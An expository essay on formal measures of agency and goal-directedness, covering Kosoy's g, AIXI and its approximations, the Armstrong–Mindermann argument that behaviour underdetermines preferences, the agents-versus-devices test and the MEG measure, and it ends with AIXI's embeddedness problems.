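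Shah had earlier compared two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which searches through possible continuations assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, and the other looks up its moves in a table. They play identically, but if the rules for winning changed, the minimax program would still win and the table would not. A commenter on Campolo's post added that programs that search are generally simpler and need less data than programs that go straight from observation to action, but take longer to run. Campolo concludes that a training process that favours short programs is more likely to produce one that itself searches for ways to achieve something.

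Shah objected that low complexity is not sufficient for goal-directedness, since "always take action A" is about as simple as a policy can be but has no meaningful goal. Campolo agreed, saying that this policy lacks robustness because it does nothing to ensure that it can still take action A if something gets in the way. Suppose someone fits a cover over button A, with a lever that lifts it. An agent that wanted A pressed would pull the lever, while a mechanical finger that always pushes in the same place would keep pushing against the cover.

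Another commenter suggested locality as the missing condition, because the goal of "always A" concerns only the policy's own output. Campolo found this useful too, but did not think a goal always has to be about the outside world. A ban on local goals would also have the same problems as a ban on utility functions that mention the agent's own actions.

Robustness is the better answer, but it changes the proposal. It requires a policy to succeed at its goal in many environments, including awkward ones, and this requirement separates agents from mechanical fingers much more than description length does. Description length is also a poor measure of how hard a system pursues its goal. Campolo gives the example of a quantilizer, which ranks the options as a maximiser would but then picks at random from, say, the top tenth. It pursues the goal less hard than the maximiser, yet its description is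 only a few bits longer.

A short program that robustly achieves a simple goal would be highly agentic on Campolo's view, but it has a low g on Kosoy's. Campolo mentions in an appendix that Kosoy also uses algorithmic complexity, "but in a different way". The two uses conflict because Campolo counts a short program for the behaviour in a policy's favour and Kosoy counts it against the policy, though both require the goal to be short.

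### Short definitions and short programs

AIXI seems to support both sides. Its equation fits on one line, which makes it look extremely simple, but its Kolmogorov complexity is infinite because no program can output its actions. These facts are compatible because a short equation can single out a policy that no program can compute.

The same is true of much simpler objects. One example is the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all programs halts, and 0 if it does not. This description defines every digit, but no program can print them all. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* follows the usual convention that such a sequence has infinite complexity.

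Finite tables show how the two kinds of length differ. As Leike and Hutter note, a finite number of bits can encode the best policy for any fixed number of steps. For every m, some program gives AIXI's actions correctly for at least the first m steps, but the shortest such program gets longer without limit as m increases. For example, there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. If every m had a correct program among them, at least one of them would be correct for arbitrarily large m. It would then compute AIXI's whole policy, which is impossible.

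Whether AIXI is simple in Campolo's sense therefore depends on what counts as a description. "Maximise expected reward under the Solomonoff prior" is as brief as "find the exit", but only the second corresponds to a short program.

### Good approximations with low scores

If AIXI's infinite g were a sign of its skill, one would expect skilful approximations of AIXI to score high as well. A comment posted under Kosoy's 2023 research agenda argues that they do not. Let πₙ be a program that approximates AIXI for the goal U, where a larger n means more computation and a better approximation. The program has to contain the goal, the number n and a general planning routine, so

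$$K(\pi_n)\le K(U)+K(n)+c$$

The approximation's quality depends on the size of n, but its length depends only on how briefly one can describe n. The commenter uses the Ackermann function A, which grows faster than any fixed stack of powers. A(3,3) is 61, but even the number of digits in A(4,4) is too long to write out. A program can specify A(4,4) with a short definition of the function and the number 4.

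AIXI's usual goal, a discounted sum of rewards, is short, and so is the planning routine. That makes πₙ short, which keeps g low because g cannot exceed the length of πₙ. If c is 10,000 bits and the goal takes a few hundred, the program with n = A(4,4) scores at most a little over 10,000 bits, however well it performs.

A complicated goal is less straightforward. If U takes a million bits, πₙ might be a million bits long too, which leaves room for a high score. The commenter argues that g is low even then. Let W be the goal in the best explanation of the policy, with the prior held fixed:

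- If W is about as complex as U, or more so, then subtracting its length removes the million bits again. At most about 2c + K(n) is left.
- If W is much simpler than U, one can build the approximation of AIXI for W with the same n. Its length is at most K(W) + K(n) + c. As long as it does at least as well at W as πₙ does, the difference is at most K(n) + c.

The argument for a simpler W assumes that a planner built for one goal does at least as well at that goal as a planner built for another. The commenter thinks this is plausible but admits there may be exceptions. A larger n can often remove them, because the planners for W eventually outperform any computable policy that falls short of the best result for W. The score then stays low if the larger n also has a short description.

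Hutter had designed a computable relative of AIXI with the same property. AIXItl considers all programs with a length of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps to choose each action. Besides choosing an action, each program also states how much reward it expects to obtain. Taking these ratings at face value would let a boastful program win every time, so AIXItl accepts only programs that come with a proof that they never overrate themselves. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the procedure:

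1. Search through all proofs up to a set length, and keep the programs that have a valid one.
2. Discard programs longer than l and cut off any that run for longer than t.
3. At each step, run the remaining programs and take the action of the one with the highest rating.

AIXItl takes time of order t · 2ˡ to choose each action. With l at 1,000 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. But a complete description of AIXItl needs only the procedure and three numbers (l, t and the maximum length of a proof). Raising l from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lengthens this description by only a few bits, but lets AIXItl draw on vastly more programs.

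Hutter aimed for an agent at least as good as every other agent within the same limits on length and time. But his ranking compares certified ratings, which can be lower than the rewards a program would earn. A policy with a high g could therefore do better than AIXItl if no proof in the search certified its advantage.

Approximations of AIXI that run on ordinary computers are also short. Joel Veness and colleagues built one that samples possible futures at random instead of examining all of them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) reports that this program learned to act reasonably well in simple mazes, tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man. Its g cannot exceed the length of its code.

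Scores therefore do not rise smoothly towards AIXI's infinite score. A series of programs can come steadily closer to AIXI's expected reward while the upper limit on their g increases by only a few bits at a time. On the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, by contrast, computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents this as an advantage over the Turing test, which shows little incremental progress because a machine either passes or fails. The unbounded g has a similar weakness at the top of its scale.

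### What a program needs for a high score

Computable policies with a high g do exist, but they must contain a lot of information that no short program can generate. Suppose that g(π) is G, and that the goal U and the machine M give the best explanation. One way to write a program for π is to state U and M, which takes K(U, M) bits, and then add whatever further instructions turn them into π. If these instructions take d bits, then

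$$K(\pi)\le K(U,M)+d+c$$

Since K(π) is at least K(U, M) + G, d must be at least G − c. The policy contains about G bits that no computation could derive from the goal and the prior. A policy with a g of a million bits needs roughly a million such bits.

A table filled in by coin tosses also contains a lot of incompressible information, but that information is useless. A policy has a high g only if its information helps with the goal so much that every policy without it does worse. It might seem that no information could be both useful for a simple goal and impossible to work out from that goal.

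Legg gives an example from prediction. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit each time. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg asks how long a predictor's program must be to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate.

A predictor of about n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing digits forever. A predictor that contains h can run all the programs side by side and wait until h of them have printed enough digits. Once the observed sequence is long enough, these are exactly the programs that never stop. The predictor then uses the one that agrees with the digits so far to predict the next digit. Writing down h takes slightly more than n bits, and no much shorter program can calculate it, because knowing h is enough to work out which of the programs print forever.

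A predictor much shorter than n bits cannot predict all the required sequences, because a program can simulate it and always print the opposite of its guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so its output is one of the required sequences, and the predictor gets every digit of it wrong. Randomising the guesses does not help much, because the program can print whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability.

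This helps defend g against the objection about approximations. Even with n = A(4,4), if a 10,000-bit program approximates AIXI, a slightly longer program can generate a sequence that the approximation never learns to predict. A policy with more incompressible information can learn that sequence, so it arguably deserves a higher score.

The blind spot has no practical importance, though. The contrarian program has to simulate the approximation to oppose it, which takes an unimaginable number of steps for each digit, so no one could ever observe the failure. The commenter anticipated this defence and thought it would be strange if g worked only because of short programs that take extremely long to halt. A simple policy can also easily do well in many complex environments. As Legg points out, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and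 then continues with zeros. A policy needs incompressible information only if it must cope with *every* simple environment, however long that environment takes to compute.

### Charging for computation

Kosoy replied that the objection was important, and that it was the reason for expecting the unbounded g to be only a toy model. The bounded version is based on the idea that a policy should have to do hard work to achieve its goal, and it counts long computations as work. It describes a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states. A program P writes out a circuit R, and the circuit turns the machine's present state and latest observation into a new state and an action. The cost C of the policy combines five quantities:

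- the length of P
- the size of R, which represents the computing time for each action
- the memory used for each action, which is either the depth of R or the number of bits in the machine's state, whichever is larger
- the time P takes to write out R
- the memory P needs to do so

The size and memory of R correspond to the cost of running a trained system, and the time and memory of P to the cost of training it. Written as a formula, the cost is

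$$C=|P|+a\log_2(\text{size of }R)+b\,(\text{memory of }R)+d\log_2(\text{time of }P)+e\,(\text{memory of }P)$$

Kosoy calls the coefficients a, b, d and e "prices". The bounded g replaces the lengths of the policy and the goal with their costs and also uses these costs to weight the environments in the prior.

Taking the logarithm of computing time makes searching for information comparable to storing it. The weight on time sets how many bits of program each doubling of computing time counts as. Suppose a policy has to open a lock with a 20-bit code. A program can store the code, which adds 20 bits to its length, or it can try all 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so with a weight of 1 both methods add about 20 bits to the policy's complexity. Without the logarithm, searching would add about 50,000 times as much as storing. With a weight of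 0.1 the search adds only 2 bits, and with a weight of 10 it adds 200.

Short approximations of AIXI are no longer simple under this measure, because it counts computing time as well as program length. Even the logarithm of A(4,4) is too large to write out, so a policy that takes that many steps is enormously complex at any realistic weighting of time. AIXItl with l set to 1,000 bits needs at least 1,000 doublings of computing time for each action, all of which add to its complexity, while its goal is still short to state and quick to check. A short program can therefore be highly agentic on the bounded version, as long as no program with lower complexity under this measure does equally well.

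The complexity of a chess program depends on how it is measured. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. A commenter on Campolo's post gave illustrative figures for a program of this kind: 100 bytes of code to check for checkmate and give the reward, 50,000 bytes for the training code, and a billion bytes for the trained network. The commenter asked which of these was the agent's complexity. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 50,000 bytes, because that measure ignores running time, so a program could spend a year training the network and then run it.

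The unbounded g is lower still if the goal is to win at chess and the prior supplies the rules, because it depends on the shortest program that plays *at least as well*. Minimax can in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, and Campolo thinks it is probably the simplest way to win at chess. The minimax program is hardly longer than the rules and the reward, so subtracting them leaves very little.

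To compare costs under the bounded version, suppose that memory is free and that all computing time has the same price p. Suppose also that the minimax program takes 10,000 bits and has to examine 10¹²⁰ lines of play, which is Claude Shannon's classic estimate for chess and equals about 2⁴⁰⁰. Finally, suppose that the network needs 2⁴⁰ operations for each move and that its training takes 2⁸⁰. The program that writes out a circuit needs at least as many steps as the circuit has parts, so minimax pays for its 400 doublings twice:

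| Way of producing good moves | Cost in bits | At p = 1 | At p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every line of play | 10,000 + 800p | 10,800 | 810,000 |
| Train a network, then run it | 400,000 + 120p | 400,120 | 520,000 |
| Store the trained network | 8 billion + 80p | 8 billion | 8 billion |

When computing time has a weight of 1, a search that would outlast the universe has by far the lowest total in bits, because the logarithm reduces its running time to 800 bits. Training has a lower total than searching once the weight reaches about 570, and storing the network has a lower total than training only once the weight reaches about 200 million. The policy's bounded g cannot exceed the lowest total of any method, so good chess can have a g of hundreds of thousands of bits only if computing time is weighted heavily.

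The definition does not fix the prices of computing. Kosoy argues that raising them lowers a policy's g by at most a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent by the standards of a world where computing is cheap remains so where it is expensive. If this is right, AIXI's score is infinite at every price. Kosoy also suggests measuring a policy instead by the lowest price at which its score becomes infinite. The bounded version no longer rules out an infinite score for computable policies. It requires only that no machine with finitely many states does as well, and a program whose memory can grow forever is not such a machine.

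Kosoy does not regard this formula as final either. The 2023 agenda proposes to replace it with a measure based on a "frugal" universal prior, one broad enough to describe complicated environments that still allows a computer to plan efficiently. Finding such a prior is an open problem.

### What remains to be proved

With the unbounded g, a policy with a short program has a low score, however well it performs. With the bounded g, it is easy to show that one particular short program takes a lot of computation to run. But to show that a policy has a high score, one must prove that *every* policy that does as well takes a lot of computation, including policies that use methods nobody has thought of.

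Legg comes close to such a proof. The argument about contrarian sequences also works for measures of complexity that count time and memory, provided that reversing a single digit adds little complexity. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, even though the goal of predicting correctly is very simple to state. However, g compares average results, so a simpler predictor could fail completely on one sequence and make up the loss by learning others faster. The missing theorem would show that such gains can't compensate for the failures, and that the minimum complexity of a policy rises steadily as its expected utility approaches the maximum.

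Kosoy has asked for a related "hierarchy theorem", which would give a series of increasing scores, with some policy scoring between each one and the next. If the steps were small, the theorem would rule out large gaps in the scale. Showing that better policies score higher would also require the lower bound on cost.

For mazes of a few squares and circuits of a few parts, a computer could enumerate every alternative policy and calculate the bounded g of a constant action, a random table and a maze-solving program, using a fixed list of goals and priors. Repeating the calculation with many different penalties would test whether the maze-solver consistently scores highest. If the ranking changed with the penalties, the bounded g would depend on them much as Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the reference machine.

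## Whether behaviour reveals a goal

A policy's g depends on the goal and prior that best explain the policy, but g alone does not identify them. For example, an AIXI that works for payments and one that works to keep a light on both score infinity. Someone who knows a system's whole policy can predict everything it will do without knowing its goal. The goal matters to someone who wants to help the system or to know what a more capable system with the same goal would do. A high score can be useful for those purposes only if a single goal, or a family of very similar ones, could have produced it.

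### One player, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour does not determine a goal, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. Their observer knows the environment and a person's whole policy π, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

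Suppose a player of the two-round box always presses A, even after a first press that paid nothing. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Plans well, but forgets the result of the first press | 1 for each payment |
| Plans for the worst total, and forgets the result of the first press | −1 for each payment |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing A, 0 for pressing B |
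| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for pressing A, 0 for pressing B |
| Presses A whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything |

The forgetful player presses A twice because anyone with no earlier result to go on would expect A to be more likely to pay. A friend who wanted to help would need to know which row is right, because a forgetful player would welcome a reminder that A did not pay, a player who enjoys pressing A would not care, and a player who dislikes payments would be better off left alone.

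Any reward function can fit any policy, because some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A helper who guesses a person's reward function wrong can do a lot of damage. Suppose the helper's policy earns v under R, where the best possible value is v_max and the worst is v_min. The shortfall is v_max − v if the person's reward function is R, and v − v_min if it is −R. The two shortfalls add up to the full range, so at least one is half the range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to this effect by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Watching the person in more environments can remove the more familiar ambiguity, where several reward functions favour the same route, but only if the observer already knows that the person plans well. It does not help when the planner is also unknown.

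### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Occam's razor seems to offer a way out, since some of these explanations look contrived. But suppose a sensible pair (p, R) has a short description. A program can apply p to R to obtain π, and then output the planner that always produces π together with a reward of zero. Writing this planner as p_π, we have

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The same reasoning covers the greedy planner whose reward function merely encodes the policy, and the negated version of that pair. It also covers the sensible pair with both parts negated, because a planner that minimises −R does exactly what a planner that maximises R does. If the sensible pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, none of the four alternatives takes more than 10,100.

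So a preference for short descriptions can never count heavily against these wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that it will usually favour some of them. This is clear for the player of the box, since "press A" is shorter than an account of payments, odds and a lapse of memory. For people in general, they argue informally, using the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person's goals has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and change their minds when the questions come in a different order. An account that settles all these cases contains information that the policy alone does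 not supply.

The upper bound on the complexity of the wrong pairs is the more secure half of the argument, because it needs only a reference machine on which operations such as negation have short programs. Someone could, however, design a machine on which the sensible pair is one bit long. Counting computing time as part of complexity makes little difference, because a planner that always outputs π takes hardly longer to run than π does. The other half holds only if no short rule distinguishes goals from mistakes. People have long failed to find such a rule, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

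Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People who agree about one another's motives must already share some of these assumptions. Looking inside a system can also help. In a poker example, Alice has a strong hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If she wants the money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter him, her program estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and stays in if it is below one half. Both programs make the same move, but an observer could tell her motive from the code. To do so, the observer has to know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and the variables in a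 brain have no labels.

### What g assumes about the planner

Kosoy offered g partly as a reply to this argument. A utility function scores about zero if it assigns every history the same value or only encodes the policy. The negated goal scores no higher, because the policy gets the worst possible result under it, so every short policy does at least as well.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, g relies on the normative assumption that a system wants whatever it is unusually good at getting. This is plausible for a chess program but less so for a person who tries hard and fails. It also allows a mistake to be counted as a desire. Describing a quirk as part of the goal might lengthen the goal by 50 bits, but if any equally good policy must then reproduce the quirk, the shortest such policy can also grow by 50 bits. The difference between the two lengths then stays the same, so g provides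 no basis for calling the quirk a mistake.

Kosoy conjectured that these ambiguities matter less as policies become more intelligent. In the first version of the conjecture, if a policy has a very high g under each of two pairs of goal and prior, a perfect maximiser of the second goal would do almost as well at the first goal as a maximiser built for it. A commenter objected that this would not identify the goal, because different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim was to serve the unknown goal, which does not require naming it. If the observed policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. The conjecture would be useful when the policy is optimal only within limited computing power and the observer has more. But Kosoy soon came to think that the formal statement of the conjecture was false.

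### A conjecture and its counterexample

A later version appears in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Kosoy does not expect a rock to have one natural utility function, so this version considers only the most favourable case, in which the prior is known and the policy is AIXI for some computable goal. Suppose the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. The conjecture holds that for every endless history there is some finite opening after which

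$$U_1(y)=\alpha\,U_2(y)+\beta\qquad\text{with }\alpha>0$$

for all histories y that share the opening. The numbers α and β may differ from one opening to another. The two goals could therefore disagree about a few early rewards, which might be too small to change any decision, but they would agree about everything that comes later.

A reader asked whether squaring a utility function would break the conjecture, since squaring leaves the ranking of histories unchanged. Kosoy answered that it changes the ranking of gambles. For example, an agent might choose between a certain utility of 0.6 and a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 0. The certain option is better because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the gamble is better. AIXI constantly faces uncertain outcomes, so squaring its utility function can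 change its policy.

The reader's other question raised a counterexample from Go, where changing the value of some strange losing position from −1 to −1.01 should not affect how a winning player plays. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, and gave a simpler counterexample in which the utility function stays the same except after some action that the policy never takes, where it becomes zero.

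In the box's example, AIXI presses A first and has a weighted score of 1.25. Let U₁ be the sum of the payments, and let U₂ be the same except that every history beginning with B has a utility of 0. AIXI still scores 1.25 under U₂, and starting with B is even less attractive, so the policy is optimal for both. But histories beginning with B have utilities from 0 to 2 under U₁ and only 0 under U₂, so no positive α can relate them. If someone else made the first press and chose B, the player should go on looking for payments under U₁, but under U₂ its later choices would make no difference.

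The penalty on complicated goals does not distinguish U₁ from U₂ when the scores are infinite. U₂ takes a few more bits to describe, but subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity. An observer can still prefer the shorter goal because of Occam's razor, but not because of its score.

Kosoy thought the conjecture could be repaired. One option is to compare the two goals only on histories that the policy can reach. This removes the counterexample, but the comparison then no longer shows what the system would want in situations it avoids, which a helper might well need to know. Requiring the policy to be optimal after every history, including those it avoids, is not enough by itself. Where U₂ is always zero, every continuation is optimal, so AIXI still meets this requirement.

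A more promising repair lets utility functions depend on observations but not on actions. Under the Solomonoff prior, every finite string of observations has some chance of occurring whatever the agent does, so the policy could reach any of them. Like any ban on goals about the agent's own actions, this excludes some ordinary goals. Kosoy's later review of progress on the agenda mentions no proof of a corrected conjecture.

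### Trading beliefs against desires

An observer who does not know the prior faces another ambiguity. Suppose a second player of the box considers the two environments equally likely, with a weight of 1/4 each, but values a payment from A twice as much as a payment from B. Pressing A first gives a weighted total of 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25, and pressing B first gives 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.0. A player who values all payments equally but considers A twice as likely to pay has the same totals for these and all other policies, so an observer could not tell the two players apart by their choices.

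Kosoy recognises this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and suggests trying to recover only the product of the prior and the utility function. The product is enough to predict the player's choices, but it may not be enough to help the player. A friend who knew that B was the paying button would want to know whether the player was mistaken about A or especially liked it.

A corrected conjecture would also be most precise for the policies that need the least help. Kosoy expects that an observer can infer a goal precisely only as g goes to infinity, but a policy with infinite g is already optimal, so a helper could not improve on it. At any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the helper some advantage, such as faster computing hardware.

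### The probability that a system is an agent

Other measures score how well a goal accounts for a system's behaviour, on a scale with an upper limit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description maps each input directly to an output, and an agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

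Let x be the inputs so far and y the outputs. M_d is the average probability that all the device descriptions give to y, weighted by their prior probabilities, and M_g is the same average for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out considering agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional errors. The values below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower value means a better fit.

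| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
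| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gets a higher probability than the direct trip to the magenta one because the blue balloon is hard to reach, so the longer path provides more evidence despite its mistakes. For the path that changes target, the agent model allowed occasional switches between goals. Without that allowance, the path's cost was 92.1, which would have made it look like the path of a device.

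These results match intuition, but they depend on which goals are on the list. "Avoid walls" is not among the four, so the comparison cannot show how well that goal would explain the wall-follower. The experimenters also chose the triangle's moves themselves, so there was no independent fact about its goal that the formula could reveal.

A larger list of devices brings a different problem. Orseau and colleagues consider using the Solomonoff prior for devices, which includes every computable rule, and one of those rules is a general planner that takes a goal and pursues it. If this planner is c bits long, describing any computable agent as a device takes at most c bits more than describing it as an agent. The odds in favour of agency can therefore never exceed about 2ᶜ to 1, however sophisticated the agent is. As a commenter pointed out to Kosoy, a deterministic device can also be described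 as an agent with only a small increase in length if the list of goals includes reward functions that merely encode a policy. Comparing the two descriptions then gives much weaker evidence about whether a system has a goal.

Penalising device descriptions for computing time limits the first kind of imitation. But if agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning, almost everything may begin to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a larger penalty on goals, for example by doubling the length counted against each one. The observer has to choose how large this penalty should be.

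### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guesses instead of with a rival mechanism. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To find out what a utility function U predicts, they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. Let Π_U be the set of these policies. Then

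$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid o_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here D is a decision, o_D is what the system observes before making it, and n_D is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the goal predicts the decision well, and the second is the value that random guessing would give.

In the main example for MEG, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction in Π_U gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69.

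A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it is trying to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MEG is the same for a utility function and its negation, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. This amounts to assuming that systems tend to achieve their goals.

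MEG is never below zero, and its upper bound is the sum of log n_D over all decisions. A policy reaches this bound if it is the only best or the only worst policy for the goal. Goals that the system cannot affect always score zero. If the goal is unknown, the observer searches a class of utility functions and takes the highest score. The observer must choose this class carefully, because a deterministic policy always gets the maximum for some utility function over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

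The tests of MEG used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. MEG fell steadily as random moves replaced more of an optimal policy's moves. Measured against the environment's own reward, it fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.2 with 50%.

In another test they made the task easier by enlarging the target, and measured an optimal policy for each version. They scored these policies both for the true reward function and for the best goal that a neural network could find:

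| Squares in the target | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger target, many policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The score for the best goal found stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest target squares, and a goal that includes only those squares predicts the policy better than the full target does. The search therefore settled on a narrower goal than the one the researchers had optimised the policy for. The search can also miss better explanations, as it did with a single target square, where it found a goal that scored 34.3 although the true reward scores 37.8.

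A theorem in the same paper shows that an agent's means can look like its ends. If tomorrow's events determine everything about next week that the agent can influence, then its MEG for tomorrow's events is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. MacDermott and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a researcher can detect goal-directedness without looking far ahead. But it is a limitation for someone who wants to know the agent's ultimate goal.

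### AIXI among other optimal policies

AIXI does not stand out on either scale. If its reward comes from reaching the magenta balloon and it has learned the layout of the grid, it goes straight there, as a short route-finding program would, and both get a probability of 0.999. While AIXI is still learning, it may wander and get a lower probability than the program, which has a map from the start.

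Orseau and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent descriptions cover all computable reward functions and environments, which they call "inverting" AIXI. In that version, AIXI would fit the agent descriptions better than most systems, but this is because the observer has used AIXI as the model of how an agent behaves. With a different model, a different policy would fit better.

The formula uses only the behaviour that the observer has seen, so it can classify even AIXI as a device. When AIXI with the dogmatic prior keeps pressing A for a reward of 0.3, "always press A" describes the observed behaviour perfectly. An observer with a modest list of goals could easily prefer that description to any goal on the list, even though the policy's g is infinite.

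MEG gives AIXI the same score as any other policy that is uniquely optimal for the same goal in the same finite problem. For the mouse's choice that score is 0.69, and a program that compares two squares gets the same score. If several actions are equally good, AIXI's choice among them can't be predicted from the goal, so its score falls below the upper bound.

Scores from problems of different sizes are not comparable either. Over four separate trials, the mouse that goes wrong 20% of the time has a total MEG of 0.77, more than a perfect mouse gets in one trial. Both mice's totals grow without limit as trials are added, so MEG has a finite maximum only if the number of decisions is finite.

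A policy at the top of either scale has visible behaviour that a goal explains very well, and the goal can be as easy as walking towards cheese. AIXI can therefore serve as a benchmark on these scales only as any other optimal solution to the task can. To distinguish AIXI from those other solutions, a measure has to consider how hard the behaviour is to produce, as g does, or how many different tasks the policy can handle, as Legg–Hutter intelligence does.

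## What AIXI's maximal score says about real systems

Every existing AI system runs on a computer, so its policy is computable and its unbounded g is finite. The same is true of people if a computer could in principle simulate every physical process. This conjecture is widely accepted, though Genewein and colleagues note that the physicist Roger Penrose has questioned it. Any system with a finite g is infinitely far below AIXI, so the maximum provides no unit for comparing such systems. Engineers can express a spacecraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of light because that limit is finite, but a g of ten bits and a g of a million bits are both zero as fractions of infinity.

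The bounded version of g doesn't solve this problem, because a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and its policy can't score higher than the amount of computing resources needed to run it. Legg–Hutter intelligence has a finite maximum, so expressing a system's score as a fraction of AIXI's would make sense, but nobody can compute either score, and both depend on the reference machine.

We can still learn something about real systems from AIXI if they work in a similar way. One large difference is that AIXI is not part of the world it acts in.

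### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can physically affect the player. AIXI's equation likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can alter AIXI. It maximizes over actions at each later step, which assumes that AIXI will still be choosing the best action then, whatever has happened in the meantime.

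Real systems have no such protection. Suppose the computer that runs the player sits inside the box, and the first press of B replaces its program with "always B". AIXI can consider an environment that responds, after the first B, as if the player pressed B every time. That environment gives the right rewards, but AIXI has to arrive at it without representing itself as a computer in a box, and by the time it experiences the damage, it is too late to avoid it. Orseau and Ring warned in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent that does not recognise such dangers may behave very riskily.

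AIXI also leaves itself out of the environments it considers. Its prior covers only computable environments, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no environment in the prior contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs play against each other, each predicts the other using hypotheses that are all false. The usual guarantee that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy does not apply here, because it requires the prior to include the true environment.

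### Predicting one's own actions

One repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's predictor to a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. Ordinary AIXI treats an action only as an input to each program, but joint AIXI also treats it as evidence, so a program that predicted the action gains weight relative to one that did not.

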